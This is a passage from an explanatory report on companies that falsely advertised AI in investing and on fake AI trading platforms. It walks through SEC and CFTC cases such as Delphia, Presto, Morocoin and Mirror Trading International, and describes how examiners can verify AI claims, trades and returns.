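For a claim about data, it makes more sense to work forwards. The examiner picks one news story or one client's record and follows it from the day it arrived. If it goes into storage and no system ever reads it, the firm collects data but does not use it. In a similar case described by Quinn Emanuel, the SEC alleged that Kubient, an advertising technology company, told investors its AI had taken in hundreds of millions of rows of data and caught far more advertising fraud than competing products, when the company had analysed no actual data. Its former chief executive pleaded guilty in a related criminal case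 over accounting fraud and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison.

Regulators can also check a firm's bills and contracts. A firm that trained a large network should have invoices for computing. If another company supplied the AI, the licence shows what the firm bought and from what date. Payments to a call centre may show that people do the work the firm attributes to AI.

Examiners should interview engineers without their managers in the room. A manager may describe the system as it was planned, but the engineers know when it first handled a live order and who steps in when it fails. Insiders' testimony can also be decisive in court. On 24 August 2026, a California jury convicted Japheth Dillman, a founder of the crypto company Block Bits, of wire fraud and conspiracy. According to Law360's *Founder Of Crypto Startup Block Bits Convicted Of Fraud*, the jury found that Dillman had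 falsely told investors that the company's automatic trading platform was operating, and his co-founder testified for the prosecution under a plea agreement. The ten-day trial concerned losses of nearly $1 million, according to Faridi (2026), in *Gaming Company Founder Convicted Of Allegedly Defrauding Investors*. Prosecutors did not need to prove anything about AI, but the jury had to decide whether software worked when its seller said it did, as a jury in an AI case would.

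Examiners also need to compare the date of each claim with the date the software went into use. If Pelloway advertises its network in March but doesn't switch it on until September, the March advertisement is false, even though the same advertisement would be true in October.

### Delphia

Delphia asked small investors to share their personal data, which its algorithms would pool and use to pick stocks. In InvestmentNews' *Upstart manager seeks to unseat S&P 500*, chief executive Andrew Peek said the data included users' credit card, social media, location and trading data, and that analysing it "will play an integral role in the evolution of our trading algorithms".

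That was a plan, which a firm may advertise if it makes clear that it is one. Elsewhere Delphia wrote in the present tense, as though the system already worked. The dates below come from Mayer Brown, the law firm Davis Polk (2024) and Crowell & Moring's *SEC Enforcement Actions Signal Enhanced Scrutiny Around "AI Washing"* (2024).

| Date | What Delphia told clients and the public | Its dealings with the SEC |
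|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | Begins to say in its brochure and on its website that it uses AI and client data | |
| September 2019 | | Registers as an adviser |
| December 2019 | Says in a press release that machine learning analyses its members' data | |
| November 2020 | Says on its website that client data makes its AI smarter | |
| July 2021 | | Admits to examiners that it has not used client data and has no algorithm that could |
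| August 2021 | Corrects its brochure | |
| October 2021 | | Promises to review its marketing and correct false statements |
| 2021–2022 | Tells new clients by email that their data is helping to train its algorithm | |
| November 2022 | Says in a press release that its algorithms combine members' data with commercial data | |
| August 2023 | Makes the last of the false claims | |
| January 2024 | | Ends its registration |
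| March 2024 | | Settles and pays a $225,000 penalty |

The SEC found that client data never reached Delphia's investing algorithms in these years. Examiners learned this by asking Delphia and did not need to read its code.

Delphia did collect some client data intermittently between 2019 and 2023, so a check that only asked to see the data might have missed that the algorithm never used it. The Logic, a Canadian news site, writes that the idea never left the planning stage, which is a fair description of the algorithm but not of the data collection. Some clients therefore gave Delphia personal information that was never used for its intended purpose.

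The correction of August 2021 was also easy to miss. An adviser's brochure includes a summary of material changes, where existing clients can see what is new. Delphia left the correction out of that summary, although Crowell & Moring note that it concerned a core part of the service. Delphia told certain investors that it was not using client data because it had not yet collected enough to learn anything from, but in the same period it was telling new clients by email that it was already using their data.

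Anyone who knew about the July 2021 admission would have known that the November 2022 press release was false. The SEC nevertheless charged Delphia only under provisions that do not require intent, and it attributed the repeated claims to poor review. According to Mayer Brown, several employees and consultants helped approve advertisements, but Delphia never clearly defined their responsibilities. It had some advertising procedures but none for social media, where a 2022 post containing the claim stayed up until 2023.

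Delphia had meanwhile created the post of compliance manager and hired two outside compliance firms, yet the claim about client data remained in its welcome email. A company usually writes such an email once and then sends it for years, and the person who answers the SEC's questions may never see it. Delphia needed a list of every place where it had made the claim, like the one an examiner draws up at the start of an examination.

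The SEC considered the claims material because Delphia had presented its algorithms as a key difference from other advisers. Peek told The Logic that Delphia neither admitted nor denied the SEC's allegations. When Delphia gave up its registration, it moved its five pooled investment funds to a newly formed adviser, according to Thomson Reuters.

### Global Predictions

Global Predictions registered with the SEC on 14 August 2023 and settled seven months later. It promoted its registration heavily. Fox Business' *AI-powered investment platform becomes first non-human financial advisor regulated by SEC* reports that the company described its product, PortfolioPilot, as "completely software", with no human involved in giving advice. But the SEC had registered a company in the ordinary way, and the same article says that chief executive Alexander Harmsen and the chief compliance officer had to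 pass the Series 65, the usual exam for human advisers.

Global Predictions had no evidence for its claim to be the first regulated AI adviser. To support it, the firm would have needed to define "AI adviser" and then check that no earlier registrant met the definition. Robo-advisers had been registering for over a decade. Delphia had been registered since 2019 and had falsely claimed to use AI since then.

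The company's claim to offer "expert AI-driven forecasts" failed for a different reason. According to Financial Planning, the chatbot passed on recommendations from a robo-adviser that used conventional algorithms. An examiner who tested the chatbot would have received fluent answers about which assets to hold, and could easily have concluded that AI was choosing them. To discover otherwise, the examiner would have had to trace the recommendations back to the robo-adviser.

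Global Predictions also said that its models were "outperforming IMF forecasts by 34%". According to Davis Polk, the company did not say what the 34% measured and had kept no records to support it. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) publishes forecasts of growth, inflation and other measures for nearly every country, so the claim could have referred to many different forecasts. It might have meant that the company's average error was 34% smaller, or that its forecast beat the IMF's 34% more often than the reverse. Nobody could show that such an unclear claim was wrong, but the Marketing Rule did not require the SEC to do so.

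Global Predictions also advertised that its tax-loss harvesting, which means selling losing investments to reduce a tax bill, could save users "thousands of dollars", but it did not offer the service. Two people who gave testimonials had outside business relationships with the chief executive, and a third was a close relative. The client contract stated that the company did not give investment advice, while its Form ADV stated that it did. Examiners find contradictions like this by comparing all of a firm's documents.

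Global Predictions' review process also failed in a different way from Delphia's. Crowell & Moring report that the company failed to carry out policies requiring approval of marketing before publication, and failed to keep a log of approvals. Besides paying the penalty, it removed the advertisements and hired a consultant to review its marketing.

### The Rimar order

Rimar offered automated trading that it said was driven by AI. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2024) examines the claims in Rimar's sales pitch one by one and finds that most did not match its actual business.

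According to the order, Itai Liptz controlled two firms from a private home in Burlingame, California, and was their only employee. Rimar LLC was a state-registered investment adviser. Its owner, Rimar USA, sold investors SAFEs, agreements that promise a share of a company if certain events occur later. Clifford Boro, a board member, received a monthly fee for finding investors and relied on Liptz for the accuracy of what he sent them. Between May 2022 and April 2023 they raised $3.725 million from 45 investors.

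Liptz and Boro repeatedly said that Rimar LLC managed between $16 million and $20 million. It actually managed less than $2 million in 2022, when investors signed about three quarters of the SAFEs, and the amount peaked at $11 million in March 2023. The advertised total included the assets of several overseas companies, which Rimar LLC neither controlled nor advised.

The pitch described a large operation of coders and data processing, which is hard to reconcile with a staff of one. It also described an AI-driven platform for trading shares and crypto, among other things. The SEC found that Rimar LLC had no trading application while it was raising the money, and never had a platform for shares or crypto. Rimar LLC did have a business, and by mid-2023 it reported advising 54 clients on futures trading. The coders and computers apparently belonged to the overseas companies. Whether their technology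 worked made no difference to the case, because Rimar had presented it as its own.

A short paragraph deals with a "hedge fund" that Rimar LLC said it managed. It had only separate client accounts.

Some of the slides listed monthly returns from January 2015, but Rimar LLC did not exist until May 2020, a discrepancy any investor could have spotted. Rimar did not disclose that these returns also came from the overseas companies. The slides presented figures for October to December 2022 as the actual results of Rimar's clients, but the figures appear to have come from one account in Rimar LLC's own name.

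Rimar had hired an accounting firm to verify its returns for those three months. The accountants looked at that one account and calculated its returns before fees, but Rimar advertised them as net of all fees. The accountants may have done what Rimar asked. An investor who hears that an accountant has verified returns should ask which accounts the accountant saw and who chose them.

At least 20 of the 45 investors also became advisory clients, encouraged by a 50% discount on the usual management fee. Rimar therefore used the same false claims to sell both investment advice and shares in its business, and the SEC charged it under the laws governing each. The order also covers $202,604 in personal expenses that Liptz charged to the companies.

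The SEC's order treats the two men's violations differently. It found that Liptz, given his control of the company, knew the statements were false or was reckless, and it charged him under provisions that require scienter. It made a finding of negligence only against Boro, who should have known better "had he exercised reasonable care as a board member". Pedersen, Chandrasekhar and Moody, in *SEC Settles Charges for Defrauding Investors in "AI Washing" Scheme*, infer from this that the SEC may pursue people who merely help prepare a false statement. The SEC did not use the Marketing Rule, presumably because Rimar LLC had registered with states rather than with the SEC.

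The parties agreed to pay $310,000 in penalties without admitting or denying the findings, according to the SEC (2024). The one exception is that if Liptz or Boro goes bankrupt, the findings count as true and admitted, so that neither can use bankruptcy to escape the debt.

Some cases against advisers, such as the one against AI Financial Education Foundation, need much less technical work. Pedersen and colleagues mention QZ Asset Management, a China-based adviser that the SEC sued in August 2024. It allegedly promised high returns from its own AI and complete protection for clients' money. That combination should worry an investor whatever the software does. The more recent cases in Quinn Emanuel's survey concern companies that raised money from investors. In February 2025, the SEC replaced its crypto and cyber unit with one whose work expressly includes fraud involving AI.

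### People doing work sold as automated

A company can also deliver the result it promises but use people where it says it uses software. Customers can't discover this by using the product, because they get the right result. The two best-documented cases come from shopping and fast food, but a person doing the work of a supposed trading bot would be just as hard to detect from the outside.

According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), an employee of an investment fund asked Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, in February 2020 how often a person needed to get involved in a purchase. Saniger replied that the automation alone succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, assuming users who represented the whole world, and more than 99% of the time for Nate's target customers. The fund invested $4 million a few weeks later. The SEC alleges that people were completing virtually all of the orders by hand.

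The fund had also tried the app, and the purchase went through. The SEC alleges that Saniger gave investors' orders priority and kept engineers on standby during demonstrations to make sure test purchases succeeded. Checking Nate's contracts and staff would not have helped much either. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, says that Saniger had acquired AI technology from another company and hired data scientists to develop it, but that the technology never could complete purchases consistently.

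The decisive evidence was inside the company. In June 2021, as Nate was closing a funding round of about $34 million, an employee who worked on automation messaged Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero". Most of Nate's staff did not know this, because Saniger had allegedly told the engineers not to discuss their progress with other employees. Prosecutors say that when people asked about the secrecy, he called the data a trade secret.

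An investor could have asked for the time taken by each order. Saniger had told one fund that the average was 10 seconds. If 100 workers each needed three minutes to fill in a checkout page, they could complete about 33 orders a minute, so a burst of 1,000 orders would take them half an hour. Software might also slow down under that load, but its speed would not depend on when workers' shifts ended. A full log of completion times from ordinary customers would also prevent any special treatment of investors from distorting the results.

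Nate did automate a significant share of its orders from autumn 2021, using simple bots that worked only on the websites they had been set up for. Saniger had earlier told investors that such bots crash whenever a shop changes its design, so this was still not the AI he had described. Nate closed in January 2023 and returned nothing to its shareholders. The criminal case and the SEC's civil case against Saniger were both still at an early stage in June 2026, partly because the SEC had to serve him in Spain.

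Presto Automation sold restaurants a system for taking drive-through orders. The SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2025), which Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings, found that until September 2022 every unit in use ran on technology from another company, Hi Auto, while Presto wrote of "our technology". It also found that Presto then introduced its own system and told investors that it eliminated human order taking, although the software only turned speech into text, which workers in countries such as the Philippines and India read to enter the order. Workers did this for every order in the original version and about 70% of the time in a newer version that Presto began testing in June 2023.

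Presto had nevertheless reported a "non-intervention" rate above 95%, counting only interventions by restaurant staff. If staff had to step in for 4 cars out of 100, the rate was 96%, even though someone overseas had typed in all 100 orders. Presto also called the same figure "automated order completion", which made the misunderstanding almost certain. An examiner who sees such a rate should ask whose interventions it leaves out.

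In January 2023 a Presto executive objected that the company was advertising its accuracy to investors without disclosing that "AI is doing NONE of the work". Presto disclosed that it used human agents only in October 2023, after learning of the SEC's investigation. In November it said that over 70% of orders needed them. In December it clarified that the 70% applied only to the few restaurants testing the newer version, and that at most of the other restaurants every order needed them.

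Those messages seem sufficient to argue that Presto was at least reckless. But The D&O Diary reports that the SEC charged it under a provision that requires only negligence, and imposed no civil penalty. The SEC took into account Presto's cooperation and its poor financial condition. Nasdaq had suspended trading in its shares in August 2024, and a group of investors bought its assets at auction that December. Presto (2025) announced that the business would continue as a private company called Presto Phoenix.

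Saniger faced much harsher treatment than Presto, although both companies relied on workers in the Philippines. One likely reason is that the SEC accuses Saniger of staging demonstrations and personally selling $3 million of shares. Presto's misstatements appeared in its filings and were mostly matters of definition, and the company then agreed to settle.

### AI in a trivial role

Global Predictions had a chatbot and Presto had working speech recognition, so both companies could truthfully have said that they used AI. They went wrong by crediting the AI with work that ordinary algorithms or people were doing.

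This is likely to become the usual kind of case because adding some AI to a product is now easy. A firm with no AI specialists can rent a capable model and have it writing a comment beside each trade within an afternoon. An examiner who asks only whether a firm uses AI will soon get a truthful "yes" from nearly every firm.

A more informative test, which researchers call ablation, is to switch the AI off and see what changes. Suppose Pelloway's neural network produces a score that counts for 2% of a formula, and the rest depends on average prices. The examiner reruns last year's 1,000 trading decisions on the same data but without the score, and 994 come out the same. Pelloway does use a neural network, but the network changed only six decisions, so the claim that it "picks every trade" is false.

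Counting decisions can understate the AI's importance. A model might do nothing on most days but stop the bot from buying just before a crash, and those six decisions could account for most of the year's profit. So the examiner should also compare the returns of the two runs. The test requires the old data and the version of the model in use at the time. A firm that kept neither, or that rented a model its supplier has since withdrawn, may be unable to show what its AI contributed.

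Regulators must then compare the result with what the advertisement led people to expect. A robo-adviser that chooses portfolios by fixed rules and uses a language model to answer questions could honestly advertise "an AI assistant that explains your portfolio". The same robo-adviser would repeat Global Predictions' mistake if it advertised "portfolios managed by AI". The firm could fix the problem by rewriting that one sentence.

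At Global Predictions, a conventional algorithm produced the recommendations, so the SEC did not have to decide how much of the work AI must do for a firm's claim about it to be true. That question would be harder for a firm whose AI model influences a third of its decisions. Such a firm would still struggle to defend a claim that AI makes the decisions, because the model does not influence the other two thirds.

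## Checking that any trading takes place

Switching off Pelloway's neural network would reveal nothing if Pelloway had never sent an order to a broker. Many platforms that advertise AI trading do no trading. Customers see a growing balance, but the operator makes up the numbers and has already moved the money elsewhere. An investigator who suspects this should look for the trades before asking about the AI, because that check is usually quicker.

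### How a fake trading platform works

The SEC's complaint against Morocoin, two other platforms and four investment clubs describes such a scheme stage by stage. No court has tested the allegations, but the stages closely match those in later cases.

The scheme begins with social media advertisements that lead people to a WhatsApp group, where a supposed expert gives free AI tips. Some organisers invent the expert, while others use a real person's name. The tips cost the organisers almost nothing. About half of all guesses on whether a share will rise tomorrow are right by chance, so members soon see some successes.

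The expert then recommends a particular platform. The AI Wealth and Lane Wealth clubs sent their members to Morocoin, AI Investment Education Foundation to Berge, and Zenith to Cirkor. The sites displayed real-time crypto prices, so a member who compared them with prices elsewhere might have found nothing wrong. Morocoin and Cirkor both claimed to have $150 million of insurance against theft, and both called themselves the "World's First Stablecoin Trading Center" (a stablecoin is a crypto token meant to keep a steady value, usually one dollar).

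To make a deposit, members sent crypto to an address the platform gave them, wired money to a bank account, or handed cash to a courier. The bank accounts belonged to strangers, whom the platforms described as "merchants" or "dealers" who would convert the money into crypto. The same amount then appeared in the member's account on the site. This must have reassured members, but the operator only had to change a number on a web page to make the deposit appear.

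The sites showed losses as well as profits. Losses make a fake account more believable, and they gave the organisers a reason to ask for more money. The organisers told members that the best way to earn more, or to win back their losses, was to buy new crypto tokens in "Security Token Offerings", which they compared to a company's first sale of shares. All three companies behind the tokens were fictitious. AI Wealth's professor said his AI program valued one of them, SatCommTech, at $20 billion, and called it a "0 risk project" that would return at least 20 times the investment. Another Morocoin customer gave a courier $50,000 in cash to buy a different token and came to believe he had made about $300,000.

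The platforms also offered loans to buy more tokens, with the clubs as guarantors. One investor paid $18,900 in cash and wired $97,000, then took what she thought was an $800,000 loan from Cirkor. Cirkor lent her nothing and simply added $800,000 to the balance on her screen. She thought she had made more than $25 million. But the platforms told borrowers that before they could withdraw anything, they had to repay their loans with money from outside their accounts. Borrowers could therefore end up sending real money to repay loans they had never received. The clubs also pressed members to repay, and Lane Wealth's assistant warned that the club would go bankrupt if they did not.

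Members without loans faced other obstacles. In June 2024 Morocoin announced that the SEC and another authority were investigating it and would freeze all accounts for about three years. It gave members ten days to withdraw their assets and offered faster withdrawals for a fee. Berge and Cirkor posted similar notices in January 2025. Members had to pay these fees, too, from outside their accounts. A genuine broker could deduct its fee from the customer's balance, but these balances were worthless to the platforms as well as the customers. According to the SEC, nobody who paid could withdraw anything, and the platforms eventually shut everyone out. The SEC attributes most of the losses to the token offerings and to members' payments to try to withdraw.

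### Proving that nobody traded

A real trade leaves records with people whom the bot's seller does not control. If Pelloway's bot buys 200 shares at 10:42, somebody else sells them, the exchange records the match, the broker confirms the purchase, and cash leaves the account. Because a seller who invents trades can also forge the paperwork, an investigator should get these records directly from the exchange and the broker.

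Crypto platforms are harder to check because the platform often acts as the exchange. Even genuine exchanges record most customers' trades in their own databases. Coins generally move on a blockchain, a public ledger of crypto transfers, only when customers deposit or withdraw them. So a trade with no blockchain record may still be real. Checking who took the other side of the trade is more useful. The SEC alleges that the crypto assets Morocoin's customers supposedly traded did not exist outside the scheme. If so, no outsider could have bought or sold them.

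Investigators can also trace customers' money. If nearly all of it went back to customers or to somebody else, little remains for trading. Nathan Fuller, a Texan, allegedly raised $12.3 million for AI arbitrage bots. According to Particle News, the SEC alleges that about $6.2 million went on Fuller's personal expenses, $5.5 million went to earlier investors, and only $380,000 bought any crypto. Those sums account for nearly all of the $12.3 million. Bloomberg Law's *Texas Man Ran $12.3 Million AI-Based Crypto Scheme, SEC Says* (2026) reports that Fuller allegedly guaranteed profits of over 100% in as little as 21 days. Even a bot that earned such returns would have struggled to support $12.3 million of investments by trading 3% of the money, and the SEC says that the few purchases made no profit.

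Fuller also allegedly showed investors fabricated account statements and a letter from an auditor. According to Particle News, the audit firm was fake and AI had generated the letter. In 2025, a bankruptcy court refused to release Fuller from his debts after he admitted fabricating documents.

In the Morocoin case, investigators identified at least 27 US bank accounts that the platforms or their associates used to receive and move customers' money. Money from all three platforms passed through one of these accounts, which is strong evidence that the platforms were not separate businesses. One Morocoin customer sent over $1 million to China and Hong Kong in seven wires, and a Cirkor customer sent over $1.4 million to a bank in Indonesia.

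Tracing crypto is similar, except that the records are public and don't include names. An investigator starts with the address a victim paid and follows the transfers from there. If payments from different victims meet at the same address, the same people are probably collecting them. The trail is most useful when it reaches an exchange that has checked its customers' identities, because investigators can then demand the account holder's name. Morocoin and the other platforms made this harder by taking deposits in unhosted wallets, which no company manages and anyone can open without proof of identity, and by moving the money between blockchains.

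The SEC traced $7.4 million in crypto from 57 US investors and $6.6 million in ordinary money from 26, though the two groups may overlap. The $14 million total is a minimum because it covers only the victims investigators have found. Tracing is also better at showing where money went than who took it. Some of the crypto passed through accounts held by Chinese or Burmese people in south-east Asia, but they may only have lent or sold their accounts to somebody else. The SEC sued seven companies in this case but no individuals.

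A successful withdrawal is weak evidence that a platform is genuine, because the operator of a Ponzi scheme pays earlier investors with money from later ones. Investors who receive these payments often recommend the scheme to friends.

### Mirror Trading International

Cornelius Steynberg founded Mirror Trading International (MTI) in South Africa in April 2019. When the CFTC (2022) sued, it called the case its largest involving bitcoin fraud. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas entered judgment against Steynberg by default, but the evidence is better than in most default judgments because the order cites records from MTI's broker and testimony that Steynberg gave under oath to South Africa's financial regulator in July 2020.

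MTI began with some real trading. At least 361 members had accounts in their own names at FXChoice, a broker in Belize. Steynberg testified that human traders managed these accounts, made money in April and May, and then lost about 80% in June.

MTI then told its members it had a trading system that could recover the losses. It said licensing restrictions prevented it from using the system in members' individual accounts, so they would have to move their money into a single pool. But Steynberg told the regulator that pooling the money was the only way to stop people from stealing the trades. The change made MTI much harder to check, because members could no longer look at their own accounts with the broker, and Steynberg alone controlled the wallets that received their bitcoin.

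The CFTC also alleges that the bot appeared only after the losses in its case over the $5 million currency pool. A new bot gives investors a reason to stay after a loss, because it makes the old results seem irrelevant.

From August 2019, Steynberg claimed that a high-frequency AI bot was trading the pool with the help of a "head trader" and a team. The bot supposedly earned 10% a month and had lost money on only one day. Anyone could join with $100 in bitcoin and no trading experience, and members earned bonuses for recruiting others. MTI gave each member a "back office" web page that displayed their daily profits.

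MTI also published trading statements, which came from a demo account. Brokers and trading software offer demo accounts so that beginners can practise with pretend money, and the statements can look much like real ones. Some of the trades in Steynberg's demo account lost money, so MTI deleted them before showing the statements to members.

In June 2020 some members complained to FXChoice that the trades in MTI's reports did not match those in the pool's real account. FXChoice investigated and discovered the demo account. It also found that someone had placed some of the real trades by hand on a mobile phone, which is not how a high-frequency bot trades. The real account had lost money overall.

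FXChoice blocked the account on 10 June. A month later Steynberg tried to withdraw 280 bitcoin, but FXChoice refused and asked for MTI's audited accounts. He did not provide them, and on 7 August FXChoice marked the account as fraudulent and froze the remaining 1,280 bitcoin. The private broker had found most of the important evidence nearly two years before the CFTC sued, helped greatly by its access to the real account.

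The amounts alone would have been enough to disprove MTI's claims. Members sent at least 29,421 bitcoin, but only about 1,847, or 6.3%, reached FXChoice. To earn 10% a month on all the money, the bot would have had to earn roughly 160% a month on the part it could trade. This calculation is rough because members paid in at different times, but a more exact one would lead to the same conclusion.

After the freeze, Steynberg told members that MTI had moved to a new broker, Trade300, and was still making large profits. The court accepted the CFTC's allegation that he had invented Trade300. Steynberg testified that the pool was earning an average of 10% a day there and had never had a losing day. At that rate, $100 would grow to more than $2 trillion in 250 trading days.

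By early 2021 MTI was in bankruptcy proceedings in South Africa, and the freeze at FXChoice came to light that spring. Police in Brazil detained Steynberg in late December 2021 on an Interpol warrant. In April 2023 the Texas court ordered him to pay $1,733,838,372 in restitution and a civil penalty of the same amount, the largest the CFTC had ever obtained, according to the law firm Willkie. In September the court entered a second order, against MTI itself and with the company's consent (Johnson, 2023, *Statement of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson Regarding CFTC Consent Order*). It also requires over $1.7 billion in restitution, but BehindMLM's *CFTC secures $1.7 billion Mirror Trading International judgment* points out that the CFTC may not collect while MTI's US bankruptcy case protects the company from creditors.

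The $1.7 billion figure is the value of the bitcoin at the end of March 2021, when one bitcoin was worth about $59,000. Bitcoin had traded below $15,000 until November 2020, so anyone who joined before then had put in about a quarter of that value or less. The CFTC's count of 23,000 victims is incomplete because it covers only people in the United States, and MTI recruited around the world.

### State orders

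Texas acted against MTI much sooner than the CFTC did. On 7 July 2020 the Texas State Securities Board ordered MTI and Steynberg to stop all operations in the state, after finding that they were running a fraudulent marketing scheme. A state regulator can often issue such an order without first winning a lawsuit. But the order applied only in Texas, and the CFTC believes that MTI kept recruiting people there anyway. The CFTC's investigator later identified 1,341 participants in Texas.

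States also acted early against crypto programmes whose advertising centred on AI. In April 2023, California's Department of Financial Protection and Innovation ordered five sellers, including Maxpread and Harvest Keeper, to stop offering investments in supposed AI crypto trading. Texas issued an order against another such programme, YieldTrust.ai, the same month.

State agencies often hear from victims first. The Record's *SEC sues crypto firms for defrauding investors out of $14 million* reports that regulators in Washington and Arkansas had already received complaints about several of the companies in the Morocoin case. Some members had posted warnings on social media, and one had reported a loss of $156,000 to the local police.

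### The SEC's cases

On 2 February 2024, six weeks before its settlements with Delphia and Global Predictions, the SEC settled with Brian Sewell and his company, Rockwell Capital Management. Sewell taught an online crypto trading course called the American Bitcoin Academy. According to the SEC (2024), he encouraged hundreds of students to invest in his hedge fund, and 15 of them lost $1.2 million. Sewell claimed that AI and machine learning would guide the fund's investments. Gurbir Grewal, the SEC's director of enforcement, said that neither the technology nor the fund ever existed (The Daily Hodl, 2024).

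Sewell never launched the fund. According to Digital Policy Alert, he kept the students' money in bitcoin until a hacker stole it. Rockwell agreed to pay about $1.6 million in disgorgement (giving up the profits of a violation) and interest, and neither Sewell nor the company admitted or denied the charges. There was no code or trades for an investigator to examine, but an investigator or a student could probably have exposed the problem by asking which broker held the fund's money.

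In September 2025 the SEC sued 5 Fruits Enterprises, a Las Vegas firm that had raised $4.7 million from over 140 investors to trade options. Bloomberg Government's *Vegas Firm's Options Trading Bots Didn't Really Exist, SEC Says* (2025) reports that the firm's founders, Calvin Guess and Marcus Ligon, claimed to use automated bots. The SEC alleges that they had no automated trading technology and spent most of the money on themselves and on Ponzi-like payments.

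The Morocoin case followed on 22 December 2025. Morocoin accounts for about $9.6 million of the traced losses, Cirkor for $3.7 million and Berge for $0.7 million. The SEC can bring the case under securities law even though the tokens didn't exist, because the law also covers sales of fictitious securities. The SEC is seeking penalties from both the platforms and the clubs, but disgorgement only from the three platforms, which received the deposits.

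On 29 September 2026 the SEC sued two entities behind a platform called Cryptoaiml, which allegedly took about $12.5 million from more than 300 US investors between August 2024 and March 2025, an average of roughly $40,000 each. *Fake signals, frozen accounts* (Romero, 2026) describes a WhatsApp group called "Citadel AI Community", in which someone posed as the president of Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, using a biography copied from the firm's website. An assistant claimed to be a Harvard graduate from Miami. In another group, someone posed as an adviser at the brokerage Raymond James.

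A real executive's name gives the scheme a reputation that an invented professor lacks, and a quick search would not expose the fraud. A suspicious member who looked up the president of Citadel Securities would have found a real executive with the same biography. To discover the fraud, the member would have had to contact the firm through its own website and ask whether it ran the group. According to the SEC, neither the executives nor their firms were involved in the scheme.

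Cryptoaiml's organisers claimed a "98% accuracy rate" for their AI signals, which would not guarantee a profit even if it were true. They also told VIP members that "Citadel Securities" would bear up to 90% of their trading risks. The SEC says some people sold employee stock options to invest, and that the organisers urged others to use their retirement savings.

Investors who tried to withdraw were told that their accounts were "locked" or "frozen" and that they had to pay to unlock them. Cryptoaiml described the owners of the bank accounts that received investors' wires as "market makers" or "cooperative suppliers". A market maker is a dealer who stands ready to buy and sell, so the term made it sound as if these companies were trading with investors. One of the companies was a sole proprietorship called Enjoy Time. Investigators traced about $12 million in crypto through four main wallet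 addresses and out of the country. They traced another $513,577 in ordinary money through the bank accounts, some of it to the United Arab Emirates.

The SEC filed a second case at the same time, against TSAI Pro. Claims Journal's *Fake WhatsApp-Fueled Trades Bilked Investors, SEC Says* (2026) reports that TSAI rented out AI bots that would supposedly trade for its customers, who lost more than $2.5 million. The SEC alleges that no trading took place on either platform. Neither lawsuit names any individuals as defendants. IBTimes UK's *Fake SEC Credentials and AI Trading Bots Allegedly Tricked Investors* (2026) puts the losses in the two cases at at least $15.3 million.

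TSAI's customers were renting a tool, and Cryptoaiml's were following an expert. If either product had worked, a regulator would want to know who chose the trades. The difference does not affect the evidence of fraud, because both groups sent their money to an operator who allegedly kept it. Customers who rent a bot but leave their money with their own broker can look up every trade the bot makes.

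### False filings with the SEC

Both platforms told customers that the SEC oversaw them. Cryptoaiml had filed a Form D, which it could point to on the SEC's website. A company submits this notice when it sells securities under an exemption from registration. The SEC publishes these notices but does not approve the offering or vouch for the company.

According to Romero, Cryptoaiml filed its Form D within 14 days of incorporating. It also registered as a money services business (MSB) with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, the US Treasury bureau that fights money laundering. It then told customers that it was "certified by the SEC as well as the MSB", although an MSB is a type of company, not a certifying body. The SEC alleges that "James Peat", the executive named on the Form D, does not appear to exist, and that somebody forged the notarisation of his signature.

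Form ADV offers a similar opportunity. Most advisers use it to register with the SEC, but some advisers to private funds are exempt and file a shorter version as "exempt reporting advisers". The public can look up these filings, and a customer could easily mistake one for a registration. AI Investment Education Foundation, the club that sent its members to Berge, filed a Form ADV on 27 June 2024, evidently to have it ready for its first members, and began operating its WhatsApp group the next month.

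SEC's *AI Investment Education Foundation Ltd* (2026) reports that the club of that name claimed to have an office in Denver, $1 million in assets and a private fund. The SEC filed complaints against it and AI Financial Education Foundation, which had claimed $10 million in assets, on the same day in November 2025, ten months after the Berge scheme ended. In April 2026 a Colorado court ordered AI Investment Education Foundation to pay a penalty of $1,182,254 in a default judgment. AI Financial Education Foundation received the same penalty two months later.

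On 27 August 2026 the SEC brought 38 such cases. The SEC's *False Forms ADV Filings* (2026) alleges that these entities used the forms to look like legitimate US advisers, but does not accuse them of making claims about AI. Some, such as LinkedIn Research Institute, had names that resembled those of well-known companies. The table lists the main false statements in the 38 cases and the two earlier ones, with a way to check each.

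| What the form stated or implied | How to check it | What the SEC alleges |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser has an office in Colorado | Ask whoever occupies the address | The occupant had never heard of the adviser, or the adviser had no presence there |
| Customers can call the adviser | Ring the number | The line was dead or belonged to an unrelated business |
| An independent firm audits its funds | Search the federal and state registers of accountants | Neither of the two audit firms named appears in any of them |
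| Another adviser reports on its private fund | Read the other adviser's form | The other adviser had not reported the fund |
| The figures describe this particular business | Compare them with other filings | Many purported advisers had filed the same or nearly the same data |
| The adviser works from the United States | Look at the internet address used to submit the form | Several addresses led to other countries |

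Most of these checks take minutes and require no knowledge of trading or AI. They also let the SEC sue without finding a victim or tracing any money. SEC lawyers asked the 38 entities for records to support their forms, and none provided any. The SEC then charged them under sections 204(a) and 207 of the Advisers Act, which cover advisers' records and false statements in their filings.

The checks would do more good before the forms are published. Examining every form by hand would slow down honest advisers, but the SEC could automatically compare each new filing with earlier ones and look up the named auditor. Although this would not catch a careful fraudster, it would probably have flagged many of these 38, who allegedly copied their ownership details and relied on two audit firms that appear in no register.

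The SEC removed all 38 filings from its website when it sued. It is also seeking penalties and orders barring the entities from filing again as exempt reporting advisers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for August 2026* (2026). Removing the filings probably matters most, because a scheme run from overseas can ignore a penalty but can no longer send customers to its page on the SEC's site. Some of the entities also displayed fake certificates of SEC registration on websites, and the SEC cannot remove those certificates in the same way.

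## Checking claimed returns and prediction accuracy

Suppose Pelloway passes the earlier checks because its neural network does pick the trades and the broker confirms that they took place. The claim that "Pelloway accounts grew 212% last year" could still mislead people, even if nobody made the number up.

### Whose money, which dates, after what costs

An examiner first asks which accounts a claimed return covers. Readers will assume it describes the average customer, so it should include customers who lost money and closed their accounts. Rimar's supposed client returns for late 2022 appear to have come from a single account belonging to the company itself.

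The dates matter just as much. If the same accounts had fallen 60% the year before, $1,000 would have become $400 and then $1,248. The advertised one-year return would be accurate, but customers would have made about 25% over two years.

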